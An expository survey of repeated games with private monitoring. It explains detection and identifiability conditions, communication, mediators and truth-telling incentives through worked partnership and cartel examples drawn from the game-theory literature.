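# Messages and mediators in repeated games with private monitoring

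## Repeated games in which evidence is private

A repeated game models people who face the same choice over and over and can base today's behavior on what happened before. Economists use it as their basic picture of long-run relationships, such as those between firms that hold up a price together, business partners who rely on each other's effort, or traders who ship goods on trust. Its best-known lesson is that people who care enough about the future can cooperate without a court or a contract, because whoever cheats expects to lose later. That works only if somebody notices the cheating. In many relationships nobody sees it clearly, and each party has only some noisy evidence that the others never see. Game theorists call this private monitoring. Since the early 1990s they have studied how far the parties can make up for it by talking to each other or by going through a neutral intermediary.

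### The stage game and its repetition

Players play the same stage game every period. Each player i picks an action from a finite list, all players choose at the same time, and the resulting combination of actions a, the action profile, gives player i a payoff u_i(a). In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two partners can each work or shirk. If both work, each gets 1. If only one works, the worker gets −1 and the shirker gets 2. If both shirk, each gets 0. Shirking gives a partner one unit more than working, whatever the other does, so in a single period both shirk. This is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither partner gains by changing their own choice alone.

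When the partners meet in periods 1, 2, 3 and so on, each values a payoff one period later at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. This discount factor lies between 0 and 1, and patient players have a δ close to 1. A player's payoff in the whole game is the discounted average

(1 − δ) × [u_i(period 1) + δ u_i(period 2) + δ² u_i(period 3) + …],

where the factor 1 − δ puts the sum back on the scale of the stage game, so that working together forever is worth exactly 1. The continuation payoff is the same average computed from the next period onward. Any choice today is therefore worth (1 − δ) times today's payoff plus δ times the continuation payoff that follows it, and rewards and punishments act by changing that second term.

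Suppose both partners see everything, and they agree to work until someone shirks and to shirk forever afterwards. A deviation, which is one player's departure from the prescribed play while the others comply, earns 2 in that period and 0 in every later one, an average of 2(1 − δ). Complying earns an average of 1, so the partners can keep working whenever δ is at least one half.

The general result of this kind is the folk theorem. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, credits James Friedman's work of 1971 with the version in which sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give everyone more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, reduced this lower bound to the minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds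 as well as possible. In the partners' game both bounds are 0.

### What the players see

After the players act, each player i receives a signal s_i. The probability of the signals s = (s_1, …, s_n) given the action profile a is p(s|a). Under perfect monitoring, every player's signal is the action profile itself. Under public monitoring, all players see the same signal, which may be noisy. The usual example is a market price that depends on every firm's output and on luck. Under private monitoring, each player sees only a noisy signal of the others' actions, and no one else sees that signal.

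With a public signal, the test for whether a player will comply fits on one line. Write w_i(s) for player i's continuation payoff after signal s. A deviation does not pay if

(1 − δ) × (gain today) ≤ δ × Σ_s [p(s|a) − p(s|a′)] × w_i(s),

where a′ is the profile after the deviation. The right-hand side is the future that the deviator expects to forfeit. It is zero if the deviation leaves the probabilities of the signals where they were, however harsh the threatened punishment.

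The standard real-world example of private monitoring comes from Stigler (1964). *A Theory of Oligopoly* treats policing a cartel as an information problem. Firms agree on a high price, but each would gain by secretly offering some customers a discount. Rivals must infer the discount from the buyers they lose, although buyers also leave for ordinary reasons. Stigler calculated how much business a price-cutter could take from one rival before that rival grew suspicious. With ten sellers and customers who return 95 percent of the time, the answer was 11.8 percent of a firm's average sales in a market of 20 buyers, but only 1.8 percent in a market of 400, because a rival can detect cheating more reliably from many small observations than from a few.

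Later theorists modeled Stigler's problem as a game in which each firm chooses a price and then sees only its own sales. Stigler's own setting was a little different because, as Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) point out, he assumed that prices were secret but that firms knew one another's quantities. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* offers a theory of why transparency usually helps collusion and why cartels nevertheless sometimes gain by keeping information from their own members.

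Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, stressed that private monitoring is hard less because of noise than because the players have no information in common. Public signals give all players the same record, from which they can start afresh each period. When signals are private, players enter the next period with different records and different beliefs about each other's plans.

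### Two partners, two signals

Each partner receives a signal about the other. The signal is bad with probability 0.2 if the other worked and 0.5 if the other shirked, and the two signals are independent given the actions.

Suppose both partners could see both signals. They could agree to stop working together whenever both signals are bad in the same period, which happens 4 percent of the time when both work and 10 percent of the time when one shirks. Because shirking makes the punishment only 6 percentage points more likely, the punishment must lower a partner's payoff by about 16.7, in units of today's payoff, to outweigh a gain of 1. Partners who both work still trigger it 4 percent of the time, which lowers each one's average payoff by 0.67 per period, leaving 0.33 out of a possible 1. This is a joint punishment, a loss of continuation payoff that no other player gains. *Repeated Games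 with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky 2024) shows that, in a closely related partnership game, greater patience does not reduce the average loss from such punishment.

Wolitzky also gives a less wasteful method, which works because each signal concerns only one partner. A partner who receives a bad mark pays the other 1/0.3, or about 3.33. Shirking raises a partner's expected payment from 0.67 to 1.67, which offsets the gain from shirking. When both partners work, the payments cancel on average, so each keeps the full payoff of 1. These transfers move payoff between the partners without reducing the total. The evidence in this example can therefore support full cooperation, provided that both partners can see it.

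Now suppose there is no board. A single further period represents the whole future, which keeps the arithmetic short. Wolitzky (2024) uses the same simplification in *Topics in Repeated Games*. After working or shirking once, the partners simultaneously choose between a good arrangement and a bad one. Each gets 3 if both choose the good one, 1 if both choose the bad one and 0 if they choose differently. Either arrangement is an equilibrium, so the good one can serve as a reward and the bad one as a punishment. If the partners saw each other's actions, a partner who shirked would gain 1 now and lose 2 in the next period, so both would work.

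With private signals, partners cannot sustain work by planning to choose the good arrangement after a good signal and the bad one after a bad signal. Suppose two partners, Ann and Ben, adopt this plan, and Ann works but sees a bad signal about Ben. Because Ann worked, there is a 0.8 probability that Ben has seen a good signal about her and will choose the good arrangement. Ann expects 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 from choosing the good arrangement and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 from punishing Ben with the bad one. So she chooses the good arrangement whatever her signal. Ben can work this out in advance, so he shirks.

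The plan fails because a punishment needs both partners to switch together, and when one sees a bad signal, the other usually does not. When both work, exactly one of them sees a bad signal 32 percent of the time, and both do 4 percent of the time. More accurate signals do not help, because with an error rate of 1 percent, Ann would be even surer that Ben was about to choose the good arrangement. Wolitzky notes that the plan does work if the signals are accurate and nearly always agree, since Ann can then infer from a bad signal that Ben probably saw one too. Even so, Mailath and Morris, in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, find that coordination can break down over a longer relationship when behavior depends on the distant past.

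Perhaps Ann and Ben should talk to each other. Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, considered this for two traders who exchange lychees for mangoes. Good fruit sometimes spoils on the way, and neither trader sees what the other sent or received. Applied to the partners, the proposal is that both announce their signals before choosing an arrangement, and that both go to the bad one if either announces a bad signal. They would then switch together. But the plan has Ben working for certain, so if Ann believes in the plan, she must attribute a bad signal to noise. Announcing it gives her 1. Hiding it gives her 3 unless Ben reports a bad signal, so she expects 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. She therefore hides it, and Ben, expecting this, shirks.

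Bhaskar and van Damme concluded that "cooperation requires defection". If Ann thought that Ben shirked one time in ten, a bad signal would raise her estimate to about 22 percent, and she would have a reason to act on it. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, make the general point that with independent signals and no randomizing, a player cannot tell, even statistically, whether the opponent is about to punish or to reward, and so has no strict reason to respond to the signal.

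The problem of silence on the telephone arises in a game where any punishment of one trader also hurts the other and the relationship has a last period. For games without a last period, Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, had already proved folk theorems with messages. Their results require conditions on the signals, and in their equilibria future payoffs are arranged so that an honest report does not lower the reporter's own payoff. Players can also cooperate to some extent without messages if they randomize carefully.

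### Cheap talk, a correlation device and a mediator

Players like Ann and Ben can get three kinds of help, which differ in what happens before the players act and after they see their signals.

Cheap talk consists of non-binding messages among the players that do not directly affect payoffs. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2023) models each period as follows: the players act simultaneously, each sees a private signal, and then all send public messages simultaneously. Future play can depend on the shared record of these messages. *Folk Theorem with Communication* (Obara, 2005) uses the same timing but lets the players save up their signals and report them only once in many periods.

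Since the record contains what players choose to report, a deviation can now include a lie. If Ben shirks, he can misreport his signal about Ann, but he does not control her report about him. If she is honest, his shirking raises the probability that her report is bad from 0.2 to 0.5.

Before the players act in a period, a correlation device draws a combination of actions at random from a distribution that everyone knows, and privately recommends to each player his or her own part. It takes no reports, so its recommendations cannot depend on what the players have seen. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, every player is willing to follow such recommendations. The simplest related device is a random event that everyone observes, called a sunspot or public randomization. Bhaskar and van Damme found that when their traders randomized without a sunspot, they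 could not come close to the efficient outcome even as the spoilage rate went to zero. A sunspot between the two periods removed the shortfall, because it let the traders coordinate on forgiving some bad signals.

In *Collusion through Mediated Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, Aoyagi (2005) follows Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges in using a mediator, who sends each player a secret, non-binding recommendation before the stage game and collects private reports of the signals after it. The mediator uses these reports in making later recommendations. It observes nothing directly and has no interests of its own, and Sugaya and Wolitzky (2014), in *On the Equilibrium Payoff Set in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, think of it as a machine. The play is a communication equilibrium when no player can gain by disobeying, by misreporting or by combining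 the two. Aoyagi's real-world example is a trade journal that for decades privately collected production plans from the four big American carmakers, published them, and went back to each firm for revisions.

This secrecy lets a mediator make what a player learns depend on what that player reported, which public talk cannot do. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) gives an example from one-shot games, in which competing firms hold private information about demand. Public cheap talk conveys nothing, but a mediator can get informative reports from the same firms. A mediator does not always succeed, though. Aoyagi considers a mediator who tells both players of a prisoner's dilemma to cooperate until one of them reports a bad signal, and to defect from then on. Each player, sure that the other has cooperated, hides the bad signal, as Ann did.

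These arrangements change who learns what, and when, but they add no observations and leave the signals and their probabilities p(s|a) unchanged. Two things determine whether messages restore the evidence that punishment needs. The first is whether a player who shirks, and lies to cover it, still changes the probabilities of what the others report. The second is whether those others have any reason to report a bad signal when they receive one.

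## When a deviation can be detected, and when it can be traced to a player

Assume for now that every report is true, so the players can pool their private signals, and that the prescribed action profile a is fixed, so a player considering a deviation knows what everyone else will do. What the group can learn about a deviation then depends only on the signal probabilities p(s|a). Sometimes the group can tell from the signals that someone deviated but not who, and punishment then reduces the players' total payoff much more than it would if they knew.

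### Detecting one player's deviation

The evidence about player i consists of the other players' signals, which player i cannot misreport. The vector p_−i(·|a) gives the probability of each combination of these signals when everyone plays the prescribed actions a. If player i instead plays a_i′ while the others play their prescribed actions a_−i, the vector becomes p_−i(·|a_i′, a_−i).

Player i can also choose among several deviations at random. The resulting vector is then a weighted average of the vectors that those deviations produce. All such averages together make up the convex hull of the deviation vectors, which is the line segment between them if there are two and usually a triangle if there are three. Call this set Q_i(a). Player i's deviations are detectable, with the others' play held fixed, if

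p_−i(·|a) ∉ Q_i(a).

The condition requires that any deviation by a player, including a random mixture of deviations, change the probabilities of the other players' signals from what they would be if the player obeyed. Obara describes this condition as standard in the literature.

For Ann and Ben, the evidence about Ben is Ann's signal. The probabilities of a bad and a good signal are (0.2, 0.8) if Ben works and (0.5, 0.5) if he shirks. Ben can deviate only by shirking, so Q contains just (0.5, 0.5). Because this differs from (0.2, 0.8), his deviation is detectable.

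### From detection to a deterrent

Let x_i(s_−i) be a reward, or a fine if it is negative, that player i receives when the others' signals are s_−i. The scheme favors obedience if

Σ p_−i(s_−i|a) x_i(s_−i) > Σ p_−i(s_−i|a_i′, a_−i) x_i(s_−i) for every a_i′ ≠ a_i.

Such a scheme exists exactly when player i's deviations are detectable. Suppose first that they are not. Then p_−i(·|a) is an average of deviation vectors, so under any scheme the expected reward for obeying is the same average of the expected rewards for deviating. An average cannot be larger than all the numbers being averaged, so at least one deviation has an expected reward at least as high as that for obeying.

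Now suppose that the deviations are detectable, so that p = p_−i(·|a) lies outside the closed convex set Q_i(a). By the separating hyperplane theorem, a hyperplane separates p from Q_i(a). To construct one, let q be the point of Q_i(a) closest to p, and set x_i = p − q. Obeying then earns more, in expectation, than any deviation by at least the squared distance between p and q. The scheme pays player i for signals that are more likely under obedience than under q, its closest imitation, and fines player i for signals that are less likely.

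In Ben's case x is −0.3 after a bad signal and +0.3 after a good one. Working earns him 0.18 on average and shirking earns 0. His gain from shirking is 1, so x must be multiplied by 1/0.18 to offset it, which gives a fine of 1.67 after a bad signal and a bonus of 1.67 after a good one. The gap between the two outcomes is 3.33, the same as the payment that deterred shirking when both partners could see both signals.

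The players deliver these rewards through continuation payoffs, which need to vary by only (1 − δ)/δ times the scaled rewards. With δ = 0.99, a difference of 3.33 in scaled rewards requires a difference of about 0.034 in continuation payoffs. Patient players can therefore deter any detectable deviation with small changes in future play, provided that future payoffs can move in the required direction.

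An undetectable deviation does no harm if the player would not want to make it. McLean and colleagues' definition, which also covers false reports, therefore allows an undetectable mixture of deviations as long as it lowers the deviator's payoff today by at least a fixed amount η. Their condition holds if and only if some reward scheme makes every deviation leave the deviator worse off by at least η.

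### A stronger condition

Many folk theorems instead assume individual full rank, meaning the vectors for all of player i's actions are linearly independent. No vector is then a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights. Detectability is easier to satisfy because it requires only that the prescribed action's vector not be a weighted sum of the others with nonnegative weights that add up to one.

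Rahman (2009), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, gives an example that separates detecting a deviation from tracing it to a player. An agent has three actions, L, M and R, and the possible signals are x and y. When a second agent plays a fixed action, L always produces x, M always produces y, and R produces each signal half of the time.

Suppose L always produces the signal x, M always produces y, and R produces each half of the time. If the agent is supposed to play R, tossing a coin between L and M produces the same signal probabilities. Any reward scheme based on the signal therefore pays R the average of what it pays L and M, so an agent who prefers both L and M to R will deviate to at least one of them. If the agent is supposed to play L, a large enough fine after y deters both deviations, because each produces y at least half of the time. Yet individual full rank fails whichever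 action the agent is supposed to play, since three vectors with two entries each cannot be linearly independent.

When there are only two signals and the second agent's play is fixed, the first agent's actions differ only in how likely they make signal x. The group can detect departures from the action that makes x most likely or least likely. A departure from an action in between can go undetected, because the agent can toss a weighted coin between a higher and a lower action and produce x with the same probability. Rahman built the example to show that changing the second agent's play can expose the coin toss.

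Unlike detectability, individual full rank lets the group set the expected reward for each action separately. This helps when a player must randomize, for instance while punishing somebody, and so must be exactly indifferent between two actions.

According to Obara, detectability also holds for almost all signal distributions if |A_i| ≤ |S_−i| for every player i, where |A_i| is the number of player i's actions and |S_−i| is the number of signal combinations that the others can receive. "Almost all" means that the condition would fail with probability zero if the probabilities were drawn at random from a continuous range. The inequality is not necessary for detectability, as the case of L shows.

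### Detected but not traced

Now suppose players 1 and 2 work on a joint project with the same payoffs as Ann and Ben, so a player again gains 1 by shirking. Player 3 does no work and is the only one who sees whether the project succeeds. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if both work, 0.5 if one works and 0.2 if neither does.

If both players are supposed to work, player 3's signal detects shirking by either of them, because the probability of success falls from 0.8 to 0.5 whichever one shirks. A failure is therefore evidence that somebody shirked, but it counts equally against both players. The table compares this with the case of Ann and Ben, whose signals each concern one partner.

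| Probability of the signal | Both work | Only player 1 (or Ann) shirks | Only player 2 (or Ben) shirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project: failure | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Partners: bad signal about Ann | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Partners: bad signal about Ben | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Suppose that player 1 must pay player 2 3.33 after every failure. Shirking makes a failure 30 percentage points more likely, so it raises player 1's expected payment by 1, which cancels the gain from shirking. The same rule makes shirking more attractive to player 2, who gets the usual gain of 1 plus another 1 in expected payments. If player 2 pays player 1 instead, the two players' incentives are swapped.

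No other transfer between them works either. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the amounts that players 1 and 2 lose after a failure, compared with a success. Deterring both requires 0.3 × ℓ₁ ≥ 1 and 0.3 × ℓ₂ ≥ 1, so their losses must total at least 6.67. In a transfer between the two, ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ is zero. Only a joint punishment, which lowers their total payoff, can deter both. Wolitzky's lectures attribute the same difficulty, in a partnership with a public signal of success or failure, to the fact that a bad signal is equally bad news about both partners.

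Players 1 and 2 could instead transfer what they lose to player 3, so that the group as a whole would lose nothing. This works if player 3's reports are sure to be true, but not if player 3 can lie, because player 3 gains from every reported failure and is the only one who sees the outcome. If player 3 reported a failure after three out of eight successes, the reported success rate would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, exactly as it does when a player shirks, so no one could tell from the reports which of the three players had deviated.

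*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) was the first paper to show how much players can lose when a deviation cannot be traced to one of them. Two partners choose how much effort to put in, the probability of success is the sum of their efforts (up to 1), and both see only whether the project succeeds. For some costs of effort, every equilibrium falls short of efficiency by an amount that does not shrink as the partners become more patient. At a cost parameter of 2.8, for example, no equilibrium gives them more than 0.30 each on average, while equal and efficient efforts would give each about 0.36. In the best equilibrium, both partners work harder than is efficient, which makes failure impossible, so they never have to carry out the punishment they threaten.

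Their explanation starts from the fact that noisy evidence calls for rewards as well as punishments. If a player's payoff falls after a bad outcome, it must rise after a good one to keep the average on target. When the same outcome has to motivate both partners, both payoffs must be able to rise together, so the target has to lie some distance inside the limit of what is feasible. If only one partner's effort is hard to observe, as when an owner hires a manager, the owner's payoff can fall whenever the manager's rises, so the average can come close to that limit.

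### Telling two players apart

The general conditions compare players two at a time. In *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, Kandori and Matsushima (1998) judge players i and j by the signals of the other n − 2 players. Obara explains that neither i nor j can affect a transfer between them by lying, because it depends only on what the others report. The method therefore needs at least three players.

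Let p_−ij(·|a) be the probabilities of the other n − 2 players' signals when everyone obeys. Let Q_ij be the set of vectors that result when i deviates, and Q_ji the set that results when j does. Kandori and Matsushima use two conditions, which Naghizadeh and Liu (2016) restate in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*:

- p_−ij(·|a) lies outside the convex hull of Q_ij and Q_ji taken together.
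- The convex hull of Q_ij and the point p_−ij(·|a) meets the convex hull of Q_ji and that point only at the point itself.

Both conditions can be stated in terms of a score that the group computes from the others' signals. The condition on the combined hull holds exactly when some score falls on average whenever either i or j deviates. Such a score is useful when the two players' continuation payoffs have to rise and fall together, as they do in some parts of a folk theorem's proof. The condition on the separate hulls makes a transfer between i and j possible. If the others can detect each player's deviations, this condition holds exactly when some score falls on average if i deviates and rises on average if j does. The group adds this score to i's payoff and subtracts it from j's, which deters both players and leaves the sum of their payoffs unchanged.

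The joint project satisfies the condition on the combined hull, because shirking by either player lowers the probability of success from 0.8 to 0.5. It fails the condition on the separate hulls, because either player can produce any probability between 0.5 and 0.8 by shirking some of the time. It would still fail if player 2's shirking had a smaller effect than player 1's and lowered the probability only to 0.6, because player 1 could also produce 0.6 by shirking two-thirds of the time.

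Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin had earlier used a stronger condition, pairwise full rank, for games with public signals. It requires a certain matrix to have rank |A_i| + |A_j| − 1. The matrix has one row for each of player i's actions and one for each of player j's, and each row gives the signal probabilities when that player takes that action and everyone else obeys. The 1 is subtracted because the row for full obedience appears twice. In the joint project, the rows are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5) for player 1 and the same for player 2, so the rank is 2, not the required 3.

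*Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin* (2010), Yasuda's notes on their paper, splits pairwise full rank into individual full rank for each player and pairwise identifiability, which makes it possible to tell the two players' deviations apart. If at least one action profile, possibly mixed, has pairwise full rank, patient players can reach any feasible payoffs above those of a Nash equilibrium. If every pure action profile also has individual full rank, they can reach any feasible payoffs above the minmax payoffs.

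McLean and colleagues define identifiability by how a deviation shifts the signal probabilities from their values under obedience. They require that the shifts caused by two different players are never proportional to each other, unless the deviations lower the deviators' own payoffs enough. Apart from that exception, the requirement combines Kandori and Matsushima's two conditions, which together rule out shifts in the same direction and in opposite directions. McLean and colleagues apply it to the reports of all the players, including the two being compared, so it holds in more games than Kandori and Matsushima's conditions do.

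Their proof also shows why comparing players in pairs is enough, although a transfer scheme may involve everyone. Call a scheme balanced if the rewards add up to zero after every combination of reports. By the duality theorem of linear programming, either some balanced scheme deters every deviation, or there is a mixture of deviations for each player such that all the mixtures shift the probabilities in the same way and bring a positive total gain. If no two players can cause the same nonzero shift, these mixtures cannot shift the probabilities at all. They are then undetectable, and detectability already ensures that such deviations do not pay.

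### How many signals this takes

Tracing a deviation requires more signals than detecting it. For Kandori and Matsushima's conditions to hold for almost all signal distributions, Obara gives the requirement |A_i| + |A_j| − 1 ≤ |S_−ij| for every pair of players i and j, where |S_−ij| is the number of signal combinations the other n − 2 players can receive. If everyone has two actions, the others need at least three signal combinations. In a group of three, the player outside the pair must therefore have at least three possible signals, but player 3 in the joint project has only two.

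The requirement grows with the number of actions and is easier to meet in larger groups. If three firms each choose among ten prices, detection requires any firm's two rivals to have ten signal combinations between them. Four distinguishable sales levels each are enough, since they give 16. Tracing requires the one firm outside each pair to have 19 signals. With a fourth firm, two firms are outside each pair, and five sales levels each are enough, since they give 25 combinations. Yasuda's notes give a similar count for public signals. They also quote Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, who attribute the inefficiency found by Radner and colleagues to the small number of possible outcomes.

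Naghizadeh and Liu describe a case that meets the conditions. Firms agree to tell one another about breaches of their computer security, but each is tempted to conceal its own. Every firm forms a separate belief about whether each of the others is being open. It suspects an open firm with probability below one half and a concealing firm with probability above one half. Concealment by firm 1 changes a third firm's belief about firm 1 but not its belief about firm 2, so the third firm's beliefs help distinguish concealment by firm 1 from concealment by firm 2. With more than two firms, Kandori and Matsushima's theorem applies, and patient firms can sustain nearly full disclosure by reporting their beliefs.

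Counting signals can give the wrong answer when the signals have a particular structure. Suppose that player 3 sees the project's profit, which can take a hundred different values but depends only on how many people work. Shirking by player 1 and shirking by player 2 then produce identical probabilities, so player 3 cannot tell them apart from the profit, however finely it is measured, even though three signals would be enough for almost all distributions. Such distributions are mathematically rare but not unusual in practice, since many teams are paid for what they produce together.

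A small difference between the effects of the two players' shirking also helps little. Suppose the probabilities of the profit levels after player 1 shirks differ from those after player 2 shirks by a total of 0.01, summed over all profit levels. A transfer between the two that makes shirking cost each of them at least 1 must then be 200 or more for at least one profit level. Changes in continuation payoffs can be that large only if δ is very close to 1.

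Obara divides the folk theorems with messages into two groups according to how they limit the payoffs lost through punishment. Kandori and Matsushima's theorem relies mainly on transfers, and therefore on tracing a deviation to a player. Compte's theorem and Obara's own rely on collecting signals over many periods, which makes the statistical test accurate enough that this loss becomes negligible.

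## Public reports and the reasons to tell the truth

The previous section assumed that every report is true, but players choose their reports and know the consequences. When all players report publicly and simultaneously at the end of each period, they can base their next actions on the shared record alone, whatever they privately remember. Everyone then starts the next period with the same information, which Kandori found was missing under private monitoring. Players can therefore reward and punish each other as if they had seen a public signal.

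A player's plan for one period now has two parts: an action and a reporting rule, which fixes a report for each signal the player might see. In the partner-signal example each partner has two actions and four reporting rules (report truthfully, report the opposite, always report a good signal, always report a bad one). Of the eight resulting plans, only working and reporting truthfully complies. Write m for the reports of all players, ρ for their truthful reporting rules and w_i(m) for player i's continuation payoff after m. Player i complies if, for every other action a_i′ and reporting rule ρ_i′,

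(1 − δ) u_i(a) + δ E[w_i(m) | a, ρ] ≥ (1 − δ) u_i(a_i′, a_−i) + δ E[w_i(m) | (a_i′, ρ_i′), others comply].

Ann hid her bad signal in the two-period example because announcing it would have hurt her as well as Ben. The same problem arises in games without a last period. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2005) observe in *Informational Smallness and Private Monitoring in Repeated Games* that players will not want to reveal anything that may trigger mutual punishment. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on a joint punishment whenever either of them reports a bad signal. Shirking raises the probability of punishment from 36 to 60 percent, so to deter it the punishment must reduce each partner's payoff by at least 1/0.24, or 4.17 in units of today's payoff. If Ann has worked and sees a bad signal, she loses 4.17 by reporting it and only 0.83 on average by hiding it. Greater patience does not help, because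 the minimum punishment, in units of today's payoff, is the same however patient the partners are.

### Moving the loss to a third player

Kandori and Matsushima make each player's continuation payoff independent of that player's own report. A player's report can affect the other players but not her own payoff, so she has no reason to lie.

With only two partners, this wastes money. Ben must lose 3.33 when Ann reports a bad signal about him. Ann cannot receive the money, because she would then gain by accusing him, and there is nobody else to receive it. The same holds for what Ann loses when Ben reports a bad signal about her. When both work, each loses 0.2 × 3.33 = 0.67 per period on average and keeps 0.33 out of a possible 1, no better than under the joint punishment after two bad signals. Matsushima had already proved in 1991 that two players with independent signals who report truthfully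 every period always fall short of efficiency by some fixed amount.

Now add a third partner, Carol. Each partner who works bears a cost of 1 and gives each of the other two a benefit of 1. If all three work, each gets 1. A lone shirker gets 2, and if all shirk, each gets 0, so shirking still gains 1. Each partner privately sees one signal about each of the others, which is bad with probability 0.2 after work and 0.5 after shirking. All the signals are independent. The partners agree on the following transfers:

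- If Ann reports a bad signal about Ben, Ben pays Carol.
- If Ben reports a bad signal about Carol, Carol pays Ann.
- If Carol reports a bad signal about Ann, Ann pays Ben.

As with two partners, each payment must be at least 1/(0.5 − 0.2), or about 3.33 stage payoffs, to deter shirking. When everyone works, each partner pays and receives 0.67 on average, so all three keep the full payoff of 1. No partner's report affects that partner's own payments or receipts. The partners could also use both signals about each of them. If Ben pays Carol when Ann reports a bad signal about him, and pays Ann when Carol reports one, each payment need only be 1.67.

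The partners can make these payments by changing how often each of them works, which changes their continuation payoffs. Suppose they aim for a payoff of 0.95 each, by having everyone work in 95 percent of periods according to a public schedule. With δ = 0.99, a payment of 3.33 today is worth about 0.034 in continuation payoff. If Ben owes Carol this payment, the new schedule has Ben work in 96.7 percent of periods and Carol in 93.3 percent. Ben's continuation payoff falls to 0.916, Carol's rises to 0.984, and Ann's stays at 0.95 because the others do the same total amount of work for her. The target must be a little below 1, because if everyone already worked all the time, Ben could not work more.

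A long run of bad reports could still push one partner to the limit of what the schedule allows. To prevent this, Kandori and Matsushima adapt a technique that Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin developed for public signals. They take a set of payoffs with a smooth, curved boundary just inside the feasible set and show that, from any point in it, play can continue without leaving it. At a point on the boundary, the players choose actions whose payoff today lies slightly outside the set, so their continuation payoffs must on average lie slightly inside it. The transfers then move these continuation payoffs along the tangent to the boundary. Both the inward shift and the moves along the tangent are proportional to (1 − δ)/δ, but the boundary bends away from its tangent only in proportion to the square of the move. For patient players the bend is smaller than the inward shift, so every continuation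 payoff stays in the set.

Transfers do not help at the points where one player gets the lowest or highest payoff in the set, because the group has to hold that player's payoff fixed. At the lowest point, the others are punishing that player, and each of them must be willing to do so. Kandori and Matsushima therefore add the condition that any deviation by a punisher must either show up in the others' signals, with the others' play held fixed, or bring the punisher no gain.

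Their leading example is secret price cutting, the problem Stigler described. If the firms report their sales, they can all act on the same evidence, as long as a firm's future market share does not depend on its own sales report. They presented the theorem as support for the conventional view that talking helps firms collude.

### Two witnesses to the same act

Ben-Porath and Kahneman (1996), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, asked how many people have to see a player's behavior for the group to do well. In their model, some players see an action exactly and the rest do not see it. After each period, players make public announcements about the players they observed. They found that two observers for each player are enough.

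If the two witnesses contradict each other, the group punishes both severely. Suppose Ann and Carol both saw Ben shirk, and punishing him will lower their own payoffs. If Ann says he worked while Carol reports the truth, Ann suffers the penalty for disagreement, which the group has set high enough that she would lose less by punishing Ben. So Ann reports the truth too. The group cannot tell which witness lied, so it would punish the honest one as well. But both witnesses see the same action without error, so they never disagree when both are honest, and the group never has to impose the penalty.

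The method needs at least three players, because nobody could contradict a false report from a single observer. According to Obara, Galit Ashkenazi-Golan later removed the need for a second observer. Her theorem requires only that some player see each relevant deviation perfectly with positive probability. It covers two-player games, but it reaches only payoffs above those of a Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

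The method ensures that the witnesses agree, but not that they tell the truth. If Ann expects Carol to say that Ben worked, Ann does best to say so too, whatever the two of them saw. Covering for Ben is then also an equilibrium, and the witnesses may prefer it when punishing him lowers their own payoffs. Like the other results in this section, Ben-Porath and Kahneman's theorem shows that truthful reporting is one equilibrium, in which no player gains by lying alone, but it does not show that two witnesses won't lie together.

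Noisy signals cause more trouble. If Ann and Carol observe Ben through the partners' independent signals, two honest witnesses disagree 32 percent of the time when he works, and the group would punish them each time. The threat would not keep them honest either. When Ann believes that Ben worked, she learns nothing from a bad signal about what Carol saw. Carol still has a good signal with probability 0.8, so Ann avoids a contradiction more often by always reporting a good signal. Carol reasons the same way, so their reports contain no information.

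### Correlated signals and lies that look odd

Ann's bad signal would be more useful if she could infer something about Carol's from it. Suppose the two signals about Ben are correlated, perhaps because a delayed delivery makes him look idle to both of them. When Ben works, both signals are bad 12 percent of the time, only Ann's is bad 8 percent, only Carol's is bad 8 percent, and both are good 72 percent. Each signal is still bad 20 percent of the time, but Ann now thinks Carol's is bad with probability 0.6 if her own is bad and 0.1 if her own is good.

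Kandori and Matsushima point out that a scoring rule can then give witnesses a positive reason to be honest. A scoring rule pays forecasters so that an honest forecast is their best choice. The group treats Ann's report as a forecast of the probability that Carol reports a bad signal, which is 0.6 if Ann reports a bad signal and 0.1 if she reports a good one. Ann's penalty is the squared difference between this forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if Carol reports a bad signal and 0 if she reports a good one.

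| What Ann saw | Expected penalty if she reports "bad" | Expected penalty if she reports "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Bad signal about Ben | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Good signal about Ben | 0.34 | 0.09 |

Either lie raises Ann's expected penalty by 0.25, the square of the difference between the two forecasts. With independent signals, both forecasts would be 0.2, and the rule would give her no reason to prefer either report.

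Obara uses the same idea to deter shirking and lying at once, and says a lie would "look odd" beside the other players' reports. His condition is that, after each signal, an obedient player's beliefs about the others' signals must differ from every belief the player could hold after another action or another signal, and from every average of those beliefs. In his example, two partners each get a noisy reading of the same hidden circumstance, and a partner who works reads it more accurately than one who shirks.

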